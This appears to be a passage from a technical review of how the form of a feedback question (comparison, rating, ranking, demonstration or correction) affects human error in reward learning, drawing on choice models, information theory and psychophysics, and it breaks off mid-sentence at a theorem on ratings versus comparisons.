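# Response format and the accuracy of human answers in reward elicitation

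## What a preference question is and when two carry equal information

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns from people what they want it to do. It learns a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each behaviour or output, with higher numbers for the ones people want more. Engineers use reward learning when they can't write this rule by hand. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which AI companies use to train chatbots. People judge pairs of replies, and engineers fit a reward function to the judgements, then train the chatbot to score well on it. Robotics researchers use the same idea to teach machines to move.

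A designer can ask people which of two behaviours is better, what score one behaviour deserves, or how the task should be done. Designers usually ask for comparisons. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) attribute this to an assumption that people find relative judgements easier than absolute scores. But easier judgements are not necessarily more accurate. We can only test whether people answer one kind of question more accurately than another if both kinds ask for the same information, which can mean at least three things.

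### One question in five formats

Suppose a household robot must learn how fast to drive past a person in a corridor. It startles people if it drives too fast and blocks the way if it drives too slowly. The resident has a reward function over speeds, which the robot does not know. A query is one question the robot asks the resident to learn that function, and the response format is the form the answer must take. Roboticists call a stretch of behaviour a trajectory, which here is one pass along the corridor at one speed, in metres per second.

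| Format | What the resident does | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | Watches passes at 0.6 and 0.9 and says which is better | 2 |
| Rating | Watches the pass at 0.6 and scores it from 1 to 10 | 10 |
| Ranking | Watches passes at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 and puts them in order | 6 |
| Demonstration | Takes the controls and drives the robot past someone at the right speed | No fixed limit |
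| Correction | Watches the pass at 0.9 and drags the robot back to a better speed | No fixed limit |

Besides the number of possible answers, the formats differ in what they give the person to work from. Someone rating a trajectory judges it on its own, while someone comparing two can judge each against the other. A demonstration has to be produced from nothing, but a correction only has to improve on a flawed attempt. Designs also vary within a format. Metz and colleagues, for instance, allow "equal" as a third answer to a comparison.

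Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, argue that answers in most of these formats can be treated as choices from a set of options. In a comparison, the options are the two trajectories on the screen. In a demonstration, nobody lists the options, but the resident has in effect chosen one way of driving from all the ways she could have driven. In a correction, she has chosen one push from all possible pushes, and the robot must also translate that push into the trajectory it would produce, a step Jeon and colleagues call grounding. When the options are unlisted, the robot may be wrong about which ones the resident had in mind, and it will then draw the wrong conclusion from her choice.

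### The choice model

People do not always pick the best option, so the robot needs a model of how often they miss. The standard one says that the probability of choosing option $i$ is

$$P(i) = \frac{\exp(\beta r_i)}{\sum_j \exp(\beta r_j)}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of option $i$ under the person's own reward function and the sum runs over all the options. For two options this is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It remains the default: *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the framework of Jeon and colleagues to demonstrations, comparisons, emergency stops and corrections alike.

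The number $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. At $\beta = 0$ the person picks at random. As $\beta$ grows, she picks the best option more often, and in the limit she always picks it. Suppose the resident's true rewards are 2 for a pass at 0.3, 3 for 0.6, 1 for 0.9 and 0 for 1.2. With $\beta = 1$ she chooses 0.6 over 0.3 in 73% of comparisons, over 0.9 in 88%, and over 1.2 in 95%. With $\beta = 3$ she chooses correctly 95% of the time even between 0.6 and 0.3, the pair closest in reward.

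Under this choice model, a format has no single error rate, because errors are more common when the options are closer in value. The model predicts an error rate close to 50% when two options are almost equal in value, and almost no mistakes on easy questions. Some early work on RLHF instead assumed a flat rate (10% of labels wrong, according to Metz and colleagues), which differs most from the choice model's prediction on the hardest questions.

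The same $\beta$ can produce different accuracy in different formats. If the resident chooses among all four speeds at once, still with $\beta = 1$, she picks 0.6 only 64% of the time, because there are more wrong options to choose from. The reward scale matters too. Only the product of $\beta$ and the rewards enters the formula, so doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. The difference between a coefficient of 2 for ratings and 1 for comparisons is therefore meaningful only if both refer to the same reward scale.

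Many researchers set $\beta$ to 1 or another fixed value for every format. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, object that a demonstration can be much harder to give than a comparison, so $\beta$ should be estimated from data on each format. This is a good reason to measure $\beta$, but it doesn't establish what the results will be, and the difficulty of responding also depends on the task and the interface.

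### Three meanings of equal information

In the crudest sense, two questions carry equal information if they have the same number of possible answers. A comparison and a thumbs-up-or-down verdict both have two, so each can carry at most one bit. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A ranking of three items can carry at most 2.6 bits and a ten-point rating at most 3.3, but a resident who only ever uses the scores 6, 7 and 8 conveys at most 1.6 bits per rating.

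To test formats that are equal in this sense, an experimenter holds the number of response buttons fixed and changes what the buttons refer to. One group watches a single pass and says whether it was faster than 0.6, and another watches two passes and says which was faster. Someone who guesses will be right half the time in both groups, so the raw error rates are comparable. The design's weakness is that it equates little besides the buttons, since the groups see different amounts of material and answer different questions. *Understanding the Relationship between Interactions and Outcomes in Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2021), a survey, makes a related distinction between what the learner shows and which responses it accepts. A robot can show one clip and accept either a single verdict on the whole or a separate verdict on each part, and these give very different amounts of information.

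In a stricter sense, two formats carry equal information when answers in one convert into the same statements as answers in the other. If the resident scores the pass at 0.6 an 8 and the pass at 0.9 a 5, the robot can conclude that she prefers 0.6, as it would from a comparison. A ranking of three items converts into three comparisons. A correction converts into the statement that the new trajectory beats the old one, and a demonstration into a long list of statements that the chosen trajectory beats each alternative. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching* relies on this conversion. For a person who never errs, every format it covers reduces to inequalities of the form "this trajectory scores at least as high as that one".

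The matching experiment gives both groups the same pairs of items. One group compares the items in each pair, while the other rates each item separately. The experimenter then converts the ratings into orderings and marks both groups against the same key. This is the most direct test of whether format affects accuracy, because the correct answers are the same for both groups. Each ordering requires two ratings but only one comparison, so a fair account has to report the number of answers as well as the error rate. The treatment of tied ratings also affects the result. Suppose that out of 100 pairs the raters order 72 correctly, order 8 wrongly and give equal scores to 20. The error rate is 10% if ties are left out, 18% if each tie counts as half an error, as if a coin had settled it, and 28% if ties count as wrong. A study can therefore favour either format through a scoring rule that readers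 may not notice. Converting ratings into orderings also loses information, since ratings of 8 and 5 give some indication of the size of the gap between two items, while an ordering shows only which is better.

The third meaning is equal expected information gain: the average reduction in the robot's uncertainty about the reward function, in bits, under an assumed model of the person. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write it as a difference between two uncertainties:

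$$\text{gain} = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_r\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\big]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is how unsure the robot is about what the person will say. The second is how unsure it would remain about the answer if it already knew the reward function $r$, averaged over the functions it considers possible. This second term measures how much of the answer is noise. Their example is a robot that knows only that the right speed is between 0 and 10 metres per second, and asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1. This question would be ideal if the user answered flawlessly, because the answer would cut the possibilities in half. But nobody can tell the two speeds apart, so the second term is nearly as large as the first and the gain is nearly zero. A comparison between a slow and a fast pass also has two possible answers, but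 it can carry many times more information.

An experiment using this meaning has more steps. The experimenter first estimates $\beta$ for each format from practice answers, then picks queries in the two formats that have equal predicted gain, then checks which format brings the robot closer to the person's reward function after the same number of queries. This is circular because the predicted gain depends on how error-prone people are in each format, which is the question in dispute. If the estimate of $\beta$ is wrong, the queries do not have equal gain. If one format does better, the experimenter learns that the assumed model of the person was wrong somewhere, which is useful but is not a direct measurement of accuracy.

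### What errors cost

The gain formula becomes simple for a yes-or-no answer. Suppose both answers are equally likely beforehand and the person is wrong with probability $e$ whichever answer is true. The first term is then 1 bit and the second is $H(e)$, so the answer carries

$$1 - H(e), \qquad H(e) = -e\log_2 e - (1-e)\log_2(1-e)$$

This quantity is the capacity of a binary symmetric channel, which flips each transmitted bit with probability $e$. *Collaborative 20 Questions for Target Localization* (2013) uses a similar model for human answers, treating people who answer yes-or-no questions about an object's location as noisy channels.

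| Answer error rate | Bits per answer | Answers needed, relative to no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

A 10% error rate removes nearly half of the information in the answers, because the robot has no way to identify the wrong ones. If people err 10% of the time in one format and 20% in another, an answer carries about 0.53 bits in the first and 0.28 bits in the second, so the second needs about twice as many answers to provide the same information.

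The "twice as many" holds in a search problem. Suppose the robot has 16 speed settings and must find the fastest one the resident will accept. With perfect answers it needs four yes-or-no questions, each halving the range. With an error rate of $e$, *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that any method needs at least about $\log_2 n / (1 - H(e))$ questions to search $n$ settings, plus some more to be confident in the result. For 16 settings, the main term is between seven and eight questions at 10% error and a little over fourteen at 20%. The number of extra questions also roughly doubles. These formulas are for large $n$, so for 16 settings the ratio is more reliable than the exact counts.

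Twice as many answers are enough only if the robot asks good questions. If it repeats each question and takes a majority vote, it needs three answers with a 20% error rate to bring the error down to about 10%. The calculation also holds only if errors are independent, and a resident who misjudges a clip because of the camera angle will probably misjudge it again.

### Accuracy, consistency, speed and ease

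Accuracy is how well answers match the truth, which is either a known correct answer or the person's true reward function. Consistency is how well answers match each other, across repeats by one person or across people. Researchers like consistency because they can measure it without knowing the truth, by asking the same question twice and counting how often the answers agree.

The count reveals accuracy if errors are random and independent. Two answers to the same yes-or-no question then agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, where $e$ is the error rate, so 82% agreement points to a 10% error rate and 68% to a 20% one. Without that condition, the inference fails. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give the example of an annotator who reads "helpful" as "informative" every time. Her answers are almost perfectly consistent, but they don't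 measure what the researcher wanted. In the corridor, a resident who takes "which pass is better?" to mean "which would be safer for a toddler?" will pick the slower pass every time, and the robot will learn to pass very slowly.

Even careful work can confuse consistency with accuracy. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has separate headings for ease, precision, freedom from bias and informativeness, which is better than most. But it groups accuracy, repeatability and consistency under precision, and proposes estimating precision by repeating the question. Repetition can show how widely answers scatter but not how far their centre lies from the truth. The paper also predicts that comparisons and rankings will probably be the most consistent formats. This prediction is reasoned, but it would be a mistake to cite it as evidence of accuracy.

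Human answers can contain random error, systematic shift, or both. Suppose the resident's true favourite speed is 0.7. If her answers scatter around 0.7, averaging enough of them recovers it. If she judges from video that makes everything look slower than it is, her answers will centre on, say, 0.9, and collecting more of them will only make the estimate of 0.9 more precise. In the choice model, $\beta$ describes scatter, but the model has no term for a shift, so a robot that fits $\beta$ to shifted answers can become confident in a wrong estimate.

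Speed and felt ease are also separate measures. Speed is the time per answer, and faster answers can compensate for more errors. A format with 20% errors at five seconds an answer yields slightly more bits per minute than one with 10% errors at ten seconds. Felt ease is how easy people say the questions are, usually on a workload questionnaire. It matters because tired or annoyed people give up, but a question can feel easy because the person has misunderstood it.

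### Where the correct answer comes from

The resident's answer about which of two passes was faster can be checked against a fact, but her answer about which she prefers usually can't. Her reward function can be observed only through her answers, which are what is being tested, and it may not exist at all. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions on which they had no settled opinion, or made up a preference on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. They accept that many judgements, such as a choice between a clearly good and a clearly bad reply, probably rest on stable preferences. For judgements that don't, "error rate" has no obvious meaning.

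Experimenters get around this by giving people a reward function. In the corridor example, they would hand the participant a card that awards 3 points to a pass at 0.6, 2 points to 0.3 and so on, and ask her to answer as if those were her own preferences. Each answer can then be checked against the card. Ghosal and colleagues estimate $\beta$ this way, by finding the value that makes people's answers most probable given the known reward function. They concede that the method assumes one can "incept" a reward function into somebody's head. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, do more to teach the reward function. Their participants learn the scoring of a small delivery game by driving the vehicle on practice maps, and a survey at the end checks that they understood the task and paid attention.

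Even when participants know the reward function perfectly, it may not determine which answer is correct. In one illustration from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Of two short clips, the vehicle earns more points in the first but is driven better in the second, given where the destination is. A participant who adds up the points within each clip will prefer the first, while one who asks which driver made fewer mistakes will prefer the second. Both know the reward function and neither has made a mistake. The experimenter therefore has to choose a rule for deriving preferences from rewards before marking any answer wrong, and a different rule would change the measured error rate.

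Assigned rewards also change what counts as an error. Participants can err by forgetting what is on the card or by getting the arithmetic wrong, but neither would be a problem for a resident consulting her own taste. Assigned rewards also remove doubt about what one wants, which is probably a large part of the difficulty in real preference questions. Error rates from such experiments are therefore much safer to use for comparing formats under one set of instructions than for estimating how often people misreport their own preferences.

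## Psychological accounts of why format matters

Psychologists have suggested three reasons why people might answer one format more accurately than another that asks for the same information. The formats may require different mental work, people may be poor at judging things in isolation, and some questions may overload memory. Another possibility is that one format shows people more information than the other.

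### Same information, different work

Larkin and Simon (1987), in *Why a Diagram is (Sometimes) Worth Ten Thousand Words*, call two representations informationally equivalent if everything in each can be inferred from the other. They are also computationally equivalent if whatever is quick and easy to infer from one is quick and easy to infer from the other. A table of coordinates and a graph of the same points are informationally but not computationally equivalent. Both contain the highest point of the curve, but a reader sees it at once on the graph and has to search for it in the table. Larkin and Simon trace such differences to how readers search for the relevant items, recognise them and draw the inference. They find most of the differences in search and recognition.

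For the household robot, two ratings and one comparison give the same information only about the order of the two passes. They differ more in the mental work they require. To rate the pass at 0.6 metres per second, the resident has to remember what an 8 looks like and judge the pass against that memory, then do the same for the pass at 0.9. In a comparison, the reference point is on the screen, and she can ignore everything the two passes have in common.

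This explains why a comparison might be easier, but Larkin and Simon are concerned with speed and ease. To apply their account to accuracy, we have to assume that harder mental steps produce more mistakes. They also stress that ease depends on what a person has learned. Physics students who don't know how to reason from diagrams find them nearly useless. By the same logic, a film critic who has awarded stars for twenty years may find rating as easy as comparing.

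Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) conclude in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* that people don't compare items by first scoring each one in their heads. A direct comparison is therefore new data, and it can be more accurate than the order the same person's scores would have given. Shah and colleagues use this point to reject the argument that scores should be at least as informative as comparisons because anyone can turn scores into an order. That argument relies on the data-processing inequality, a theorem which implies that processing data never adds information. The theorem applies to an order computed from the scores, but not to comparisons people make directly.

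### The limits of judging one thing at a time

In an absolute identification experiment, a listener hears one tone at a time from a fixed set and names its position in the set. Experimenters measure the transmitted information, which is the number of bits the listener's answers provide about the tone. This would rise by one bit each time the set doubled if listeners made no mistakes, but it levels off early. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller collected the available measurements for tones, tastes, lines and other simple stimuli, and found an average limit of about 2.6 bits, equivalent to six or seven categories that people never confuse.

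Later measurements gave similar limits. *Absolute Identification by Relative Judgment* (Stewart, Brown and Chater, 2005) lists limits of 1.5 bits for the strength of a smell, 1.7 for saltiness, 1.6 to 2.3 for pitch and 3.2 or more for the position of a mark on a scale. A limit of 2.3 bits corresponds to about five items.

Listeners can tell two neighbouring tones apart almost perfectly when there are only those two, yet they confuse the same tones within a larger set. Poor senses don't explain these errors, since spacing the tones further apart made almost no difference to performance in one experiment that Stewart and colleagues describe. The tones spanned 420 to 563 hertz in the narrowest condition and 363 to 652 in the widest. People's numerical estimates of a magnitude are also roughly a hundred times as variable as their discriminations between the same stimuli.

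If a similar limit applies to ratings, a ten-point scale has more options than people can reliably distinguish. The scale could carry 3.3 bits per rating, but someone with a limit of 2.3 bits would leave one bit unused, and a finer scale wouldn't help. In an experiment Miller described, people reported the position of a pointer, and their answers carried the same amount of information whether they could give any number from 0 to 100 or only the positions that actually occurred.

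It's less clear how far the limit extends to judgements of value. Miller noted that people do much better with items that vary in several ways. Listeners who judged six properties of each sound separately transmitted 7.2 bits. A robot's movement or a chatbot's reply also varies in many ways, but a person rating it has to combine them all into one number, which makes the task more like judging simple tones.

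### Judging each item against the last

Stewart and colleagues explain the limit by proposing that people don't make absolute judgements even when asked to. In their relative judgment model, the listener estimates the difference between the current tone and the previous one, then adds this to the correct answer for the previous tone, which the experimenter has just told her. Her response on trial $n$ is roughly

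$$R_n = F_{n-1} + \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(D_n + \alpha_1 D_{n-1} + \alpha_2 D_{n-2} + \dots\right) + \text{noise}$$

Here $F_{n-1}$ is the previous correct answer and $D_n$ is the perceived difference between the current stimulus and the one before. This difference depends on the ratio of their physical magnitudes, and the constant $\lambda$ converts it into steps on the response scale. The $\alpha$ terms represent confusion with earlier differences. They lie between 0 and 1 and are smaller for older differences. The noise enters when the listener turns a difference into a number, so spacing the tones more widely doesn't remove it.

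Suppose $\alpha_1$ is 0.2, the later terms are zero, and the current item belongs at position 4. If the previous two items were at 2 and then 6, the listener starts from 6, subtracts 2 for the current difference, and adds 0.2 × 4 for the earlier jump from 2 to 6. She answers 4.8 on average. If the previous two were at 6 and then 2, she answers 3.2 on average. Both answers move towards the item just before and away from the one before that. Experimenters find this pattern, which they call assimilation and contrast, and Stewart and colleagues argue that no rival model they reviewed fully accounts for it along with the other main findings.

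The model also implies that errors would accumulate in ratings for reward learning. Nobody tells the resident the correct score for the last pass, so she would have to start from her own last rating, including any error in it. If each step adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the error in the twenty-fifth rating has a standard deviation of 2.5 points. Real raters should drift less than this, because the scale has ends and people retain some memory of absolute magnitudes. Stewart and colleagues cite experiments in which the previous day's stimuli still affected people's judgements.

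The model may also explain why people use the same scale differently. Raters have no earlier item to compare the first one with, so each picks her own starting point, and each converts differences into points at her own rate. One person may score three passes 4, 5 and 6, while another ranks them in the same order but scores them 2, 6 and 9. This does no harm if the robot learns from one resident, but it causes problems when engineers pool scores from many people.

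Order effects in ratings also occur outside perception experiments. *Decision contamination in the wild* (Vinson, Dale and Jones, 2019) recounts a 1968 experiment in which people rated poisoning a neighbour's barking dog as more evil after reading about someone stealing a hotel towel than after reading about someone using guns on striking workers. Vinson and colleagues looked for the same effect in millions of Yelp and Amazon reviews. Reviewers tended to score lower after a high rating and higher after a low one, but the previous rating explained only about 2% of the variance on Yelp and 1.5% on Amazon.

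Even these small figures may be too high. Vinson and colleagues compared each rating with the average of the reviewer's other ratings, an average that includes the previous rating. A high previous rating therefore raises the average and makes the current rating look low, even if the two ratings are unrelated. The effect disappeared when they shuffled the reviews, but that doesn't clearly rule out this explanation.

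The direction of the effect also differs from the tone experiments, where answers move towards the previous item. Vinson and colleagues point out that answers tend to move towards the previous item when people identify a stimulus (assimilation) and away from it when they sort stimuli into categories (contrast). So it is reasonable to expect question order to affect ratings, but not to assume in which direction. Engineers who know the direction can correct for the effect. *Improving Human Judgments by Decontaminating Sequential Dependencies* (Mozer, Pashler and colleagues, 2010) takes this approach, which requires a record of the order of each person's ratings.

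The limit on identification is much better established than the explanation that people rely only on relative judgement, which psychologists still dispute. In *Is absolute identification always relative?* (2007), Brown, Marley and Lacouture accepted that the relative judgement model predicts most of the classic findings about which answers people choose, but objected that it doesn't predict how long they take. They also found that people are more accurate after a large jump between stimuli, which the model had trouble reproducing. Stewart replied in *Absolute Identification Is Relative* that the model does predict this improvement when fitted to individual trials, but conceded that it underestimates its size. Two further experiments in *Relative judgement is relatively difficult* also count against the model.

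### How much a second item should help

Signal detection theory, a standard model of decisions based on noisy evidence, gives a benchmark for how much better people should do at comparisons simply because they see two items. We need this benchmark before crediting comparisons with any psychological advantage.

Suppose each pass is either normal or fast, and the resident's impression of its speed varies from one viewing to the next with a standard deviation of 1. Fast passes produce an impression that is higher by $d'$ on average. This number, called sensitivity, measures how well she can tell the two kinds apart. If she sees one pass and has to say whether it was fast, her best rule is to say yes when the impression lies above the midpoint between the two averages. When she sees one pass of each kind and picks the faster, she chooses the one with the higher impression. The difference between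 the impressions averages $d'$, but its standard deviation is $\sqrt{2}$ because both are noisy. Her chances of being right are

$$P(\text{one item}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{2}\right), \qquad P(\text{two items}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For $d' = 1$ these are 69% and 76%. Psychologists call this the square-root-of-two advantage.

The comparison has this advantage because it draws on two items, not because it is an easier format. The resident would also be right 76% of the time if she watched the single pass twice and averaged two independent impressions. The single verdict carries 0.11 bits and the comparison 0.21, about twice as much for twice as many items. So if people in an experiment are right 69% of the time with a thumbs-up-or-down question and 76% of the time with a comparison, the experiment has found no effect of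 format.

The benchmark for two ratings is different. If the resident reports each impression as a precise score, the experimenter can subtract one score from the other and will order the pair correctly 76% of the time, exactly as in a comparison. Comparisons gain an advantage only if scoring adds something harmful, such as ties or extra noise. If turning an impression into a score adds noise with standard deviation $s$, the accuracy becomes

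$$\Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2(1+s^2)}}\right)$$

For $d' = 1$ and $s = 1$, this is 69%. $s$ may represent the noise that Stewart and colleagues say arises when people convert a perceived difference into a number.

The same reasoning can apply to preferences. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), Thurstone proposed that psychologists could use one law for comparisons of physical stimuli and for comparisons of excellence or opinion. But experimenters can't set up preference questions with a known $d'$ as easily as questions about loudness, so nearly all tests of the benchmark use perception or memory.

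### Whether people match the benchmark

Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008), in *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, re-analysed seventeen experiments from three laboratories and ran one of their own. In the two-interval task, two displays appear one after the other and the observer says which contained the signal. They compared this with a task in which observers saw displays with the same timing but gave a separate yes-or-no answer to each. This is close to the ideal comparison of formats, because only the answers differ. They rejected the square-root-of-two prediction for their own experiment. Across the studies, they found little support for the common assumptions that observers have no bias towards one display and that the structure of the task leaves their sensitivity unchanged.

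Bias towards the first or second display seems to be common. *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011) reports strong and widespread order effects in published data, and attributes them to observers who are sometimes undecided. The effect on accuracy can be hard to see in an average. Suppose a person with $d' = 1$ leans towards the second display by half a standard deviation of the difference. She is right 89% of the time when the second display is correct and 58% of the time when the first is, for an average of 73%, only three points below the benchmark. *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds* warns that this kind of bias makes observers look more sensitive in the favoured interval than they are. Balancing the order of items keeps the bias from systematically favouring one item, but doesn't recover the lost accuracy.

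A few studies fit the benchmark better, though the evidence is weaker than it looks. In the hearing experiment of *Object-based attention modulates the discrimination of level increments in stop-consonant noise bursts*, thresholds for two sounds didn't differ significantly from either those predicted from one sound or the unadjusted one-sound thresholds. The experiment had too few listeners to distinguish a square-root-of-two advantage from no advantage.

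Memory researchers can ask a person whether she has seen an item before or which of two items she has seen. Kroll, Yonelinas and colleagues (2002), in *Separating sensitivity from response bias*, found that the traditional signal detection model distorted estimates of accuracy. When they used models with two factors, memory was equally accurate in both formats. *Testing Signal-Detection Models of Yes/No and Two-Alternative Forced-Choice Recognition Memory* (2009) instead found that a signal detection model in which old and new items have different amounts of noise best explained the results of both formats. Whether format appears to affect accuracy can therefore depend on the model researchers use to correct for the advantage of seeing a second item.

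Tasks can give different results even if both show two items. *Comparisons of Two Variants of the Method of Constant Stimuli* describes a task in which the order of a standard and a comparison stimulus varies, and a "reminder" task in which the standard always comes first. People needed larger differences to tell the stimuli apart when the order varied, for both dot patterns and line lengths. Earlier work had found the same for durations, although a reanalysis of those data found similar thresholds for the two tasks. If the effect is real, a fixed reference point helps people even though they see no extra items.

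### Cognitive load

Cognitive load is the demand a task makes on attention and working memory, the small amount of information people can keep in mind at once. It could increase errors by adding noise to what people remember, or by making them ignore part of the evidence or give up and guess.

Both comparing and rating impose a mental load. A resident who watches two passes one after the other must remember the first while watching the second. If this adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to her memory of the first pass, her accuracy at $d' = 1$ falls from 76% to 72%. Experiments reviewed by Stewart and colleagues give good reason to expect some loss. In these experiments, memory for a tone's pitch decayed quickly, and playing a similar tone between the two being compared made comparison harder. Showing both items side by side should help, at least for pictures or short texts, but someone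 reading two long chatbot replies still has to remember one while reading the other.

A rater has to remember the scale, though she doesn't have to hold two items in mind. *Relating Approach-to-Target and Detection Tasks in Animal Psychoacoustics* describes a similar memory demand in hearing tests. A listener deciding whether a sound occurred must remember a threshold and adjust it to the sounds in the test. If she is instead deciding whether the sound came from the left or the right, she can compare what she hears in each ear. This second task may therefore need less memory, but any benefit was subtle in the data.

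A reader who finds two replies too long to compare may ignore most of the evidence and judge them only by length or tone. If many readers take the same shortcut, their answers shift systematically, which is potentially worse than random noise. This is one way that a change of format can reverse a preference instead of just making it harder to detect.

People may also stop trying when questions are hard. *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, a study of tiny misalignments between lines, raises the possibility that participants save effort on difficult trials by choosing an interval at random. Someone who guesses only on difficult questions is hard to tell from someone with low sensitivity. A tired person who guesses on 10% of all two-option questions is easier to detect, because she gets 5% of even the easiest ones wrong.

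### Where the accounts disagree

All of these accounts are consistent with people doing better when choosing between two items than when giving a verdict on one, so we can't use that result to decide which account is right. The changes to an experiment in the following table are more useful for this. In the table, "signal detection" means the simple version in which scoring adds no noise.

| Change or test | Signal detection | Relative judgement | Cognitive load |
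|---|---|---|---|
| One comparison against separate ratings of the same two items | Equal accuracy, apart from ties | Comparison is more accurate | The format that demands less memory is more accurate |
| The rater scores other items between the two | No change | Ratings order the pair less accurately | Little change if examples of each score stay on the screen |
| All the items differ more from each other | Both formats improve | Comparisons improve much more than ratings | Both improve, but tired people still guess |
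| The items become longer and more complicated | Both formats suffer equally | No clear prediction | Comparisons may suffer more, because people must remember two items |

Larkin and Simon's distinction doesn't predict which format will do better in any row of the table, but it suggests that practice matters, since people can learn the mental steps a format requires. However, Stewart and colleagues report that accuracy in identification experiments usually improved only slightly even after extensive practice, although one experiment produced a larger gain. Participants in those experiments got feedback on every trial, which people who rate robots or chatbots by their own preferences don't get.

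## Mathematical models of query choice and human error

A robot that chooses its own questions has to predict which ones a person can answer well. To do this, it needs a mathematical model of human error, and different models lead it to choose different questions and formats.

### Choosing which pair to show

Bıyık and colleagues consider a robot that shows a person several trajectories and asks which is best. The reward of a trajectory is a weighted sum of features, such as speed and distance from obstacles, so the robot only has to learn the weights $w$. After each answer, the robot gives more probability to weights that make that answer more likely.

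Many earlier systems chose questions by volume removal, which means picking the query whose answer should rule out the largest share of the possible weights. For a query $Q$ with $K$ options, the expected volume removed is

$$V(Q) = 1 - \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k^2, \qquad p_k = \mathbb{E}_w\big[P(k \mid w, Q)\big]$$

Here $p_k$ is the robot's forecast of how likely the person is to pick option $k$, averaged over the weights it considers possible.

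An answer can be hard to predict because the robot doesn't know what the person wants, or because the person can't tell the options apart. Volume removal doesn't distinguish between these cases. Suppose the robot asks the resident to choose between passes at 0.60 and 0.61 metres per second, and she is equally likely to pick either whatever her weights are. The forecast for each answer is 1/2, so the question scores 1/2. Now suppose the robot asks about passes at 0.3 and 0.9 metres per second, and half of the possible weights make her certain to pick the slow pass while the other half make her certain to pick the fast one. The forecasts and the score are again 1/2, although her answer to this question would rule out half of the possible weights, while her answer to the first would teach the robot nothing about them.

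In fact no query scores higher than one whose options are identical. Because the forecasts sum to 1,

$$\sum_k p_k^2 = \frac{1}{K} + \sum_k \left(p_k - \frac{1}{K}\right)^2 \ge \frac{1}{K}$$

and $V(Q)$ can never exceed $1 - 1/K$. If all the options are the same trajectory, the person picks each with probability $1/K$ whatever her weights are, so the query reaches this maximum. A robot that maximised volume removal perfectly could therefore show the resident the same pass twice, for ever. Bıyık and colleagues argue that the method worked in earlier robots only because the maximum is hard to find. The software usually settled on some other query, which was more useful.

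Expected information gain, $H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_w[H(q \mid w, Q)]$, is an alternative to volume removal for choosing queries. It is the robot's uncertainty about the answer $q$ minus the person's own expected uncertainty. The table gives both scores for comparisons between two passes.

| Comparison | Robot's forecast | Person's uncertainty (bits) | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
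| Identical passes | 50–50 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| She picks the better pass 60% of the time | 50–50 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| She picks the better pass 90% of the time | 50–50 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| She is certain | 50–50 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| She is certain, and the robot can partly guess her answer | 70–30 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.88 |

Volume removal can't distinguish the top four rows, and it ranks all of them above the last one, which is worth 0.88 bits.

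Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated people in four tasks, including driving and tossing objects into baskets. In all four, the robot learned faster with information gain, and the simulated people gave fewer wrong answers. But those answers came from the same choice model that the robot used to pick its questions, with $\beta$ fixed at 1. The results show how well the method works if the model is right, but they don't measure how often real people err. If people are noisier than the model assumes, the robot will overestimate the value of hard questions.

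The researchers also ran a user study, with 15 people in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 working with a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Participants first ranked the features by importance, to encourage consistent answers. In each task they then answered 30 comparisons in random order, 15 from each method, without knowing which method produced each question. After each comparison they rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the choice was easy, and said whether they could tell the options apart.

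Participants found the information-gain questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the driving and tossing tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart. Both results measure how easy the questions felt. Participants answered from their own preferences, so the researchers had no correct answers to compare theirs with, and the study reports no error rates.

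The closest the study came to testing accuracy was at the end of the driving and tossing tasks, when participants saw the behaviour that each learned reward function would produce. They preferred the behaviour from the reward function learned with information gain. This may be partly because they made fewer mistakes when answering those questions, but the questions also differed in how much a correct answer would reveal. Every question was a pairwise comparison, so the study can't show whether people answer comparisons more accurately than other formats.

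### When a comparison beats two ratings

Shah and colleagues analyse the choice between ratings and comparisons. In their model, each of $d$ items has a true quality. A rating is that quality plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_c$. In a comparison, the person perceives the difference between two qualities plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma_o$, and reports only which item seems better. The experimenter can collect $n$ answers and spreads them evenly, over the items if they are ratings and over all pairs if they are comparisons.

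Their theorem concerns the minimax error, which is the mean squared error per item that the best possible estimation method would have in the worst case. When $n$ is large, it is

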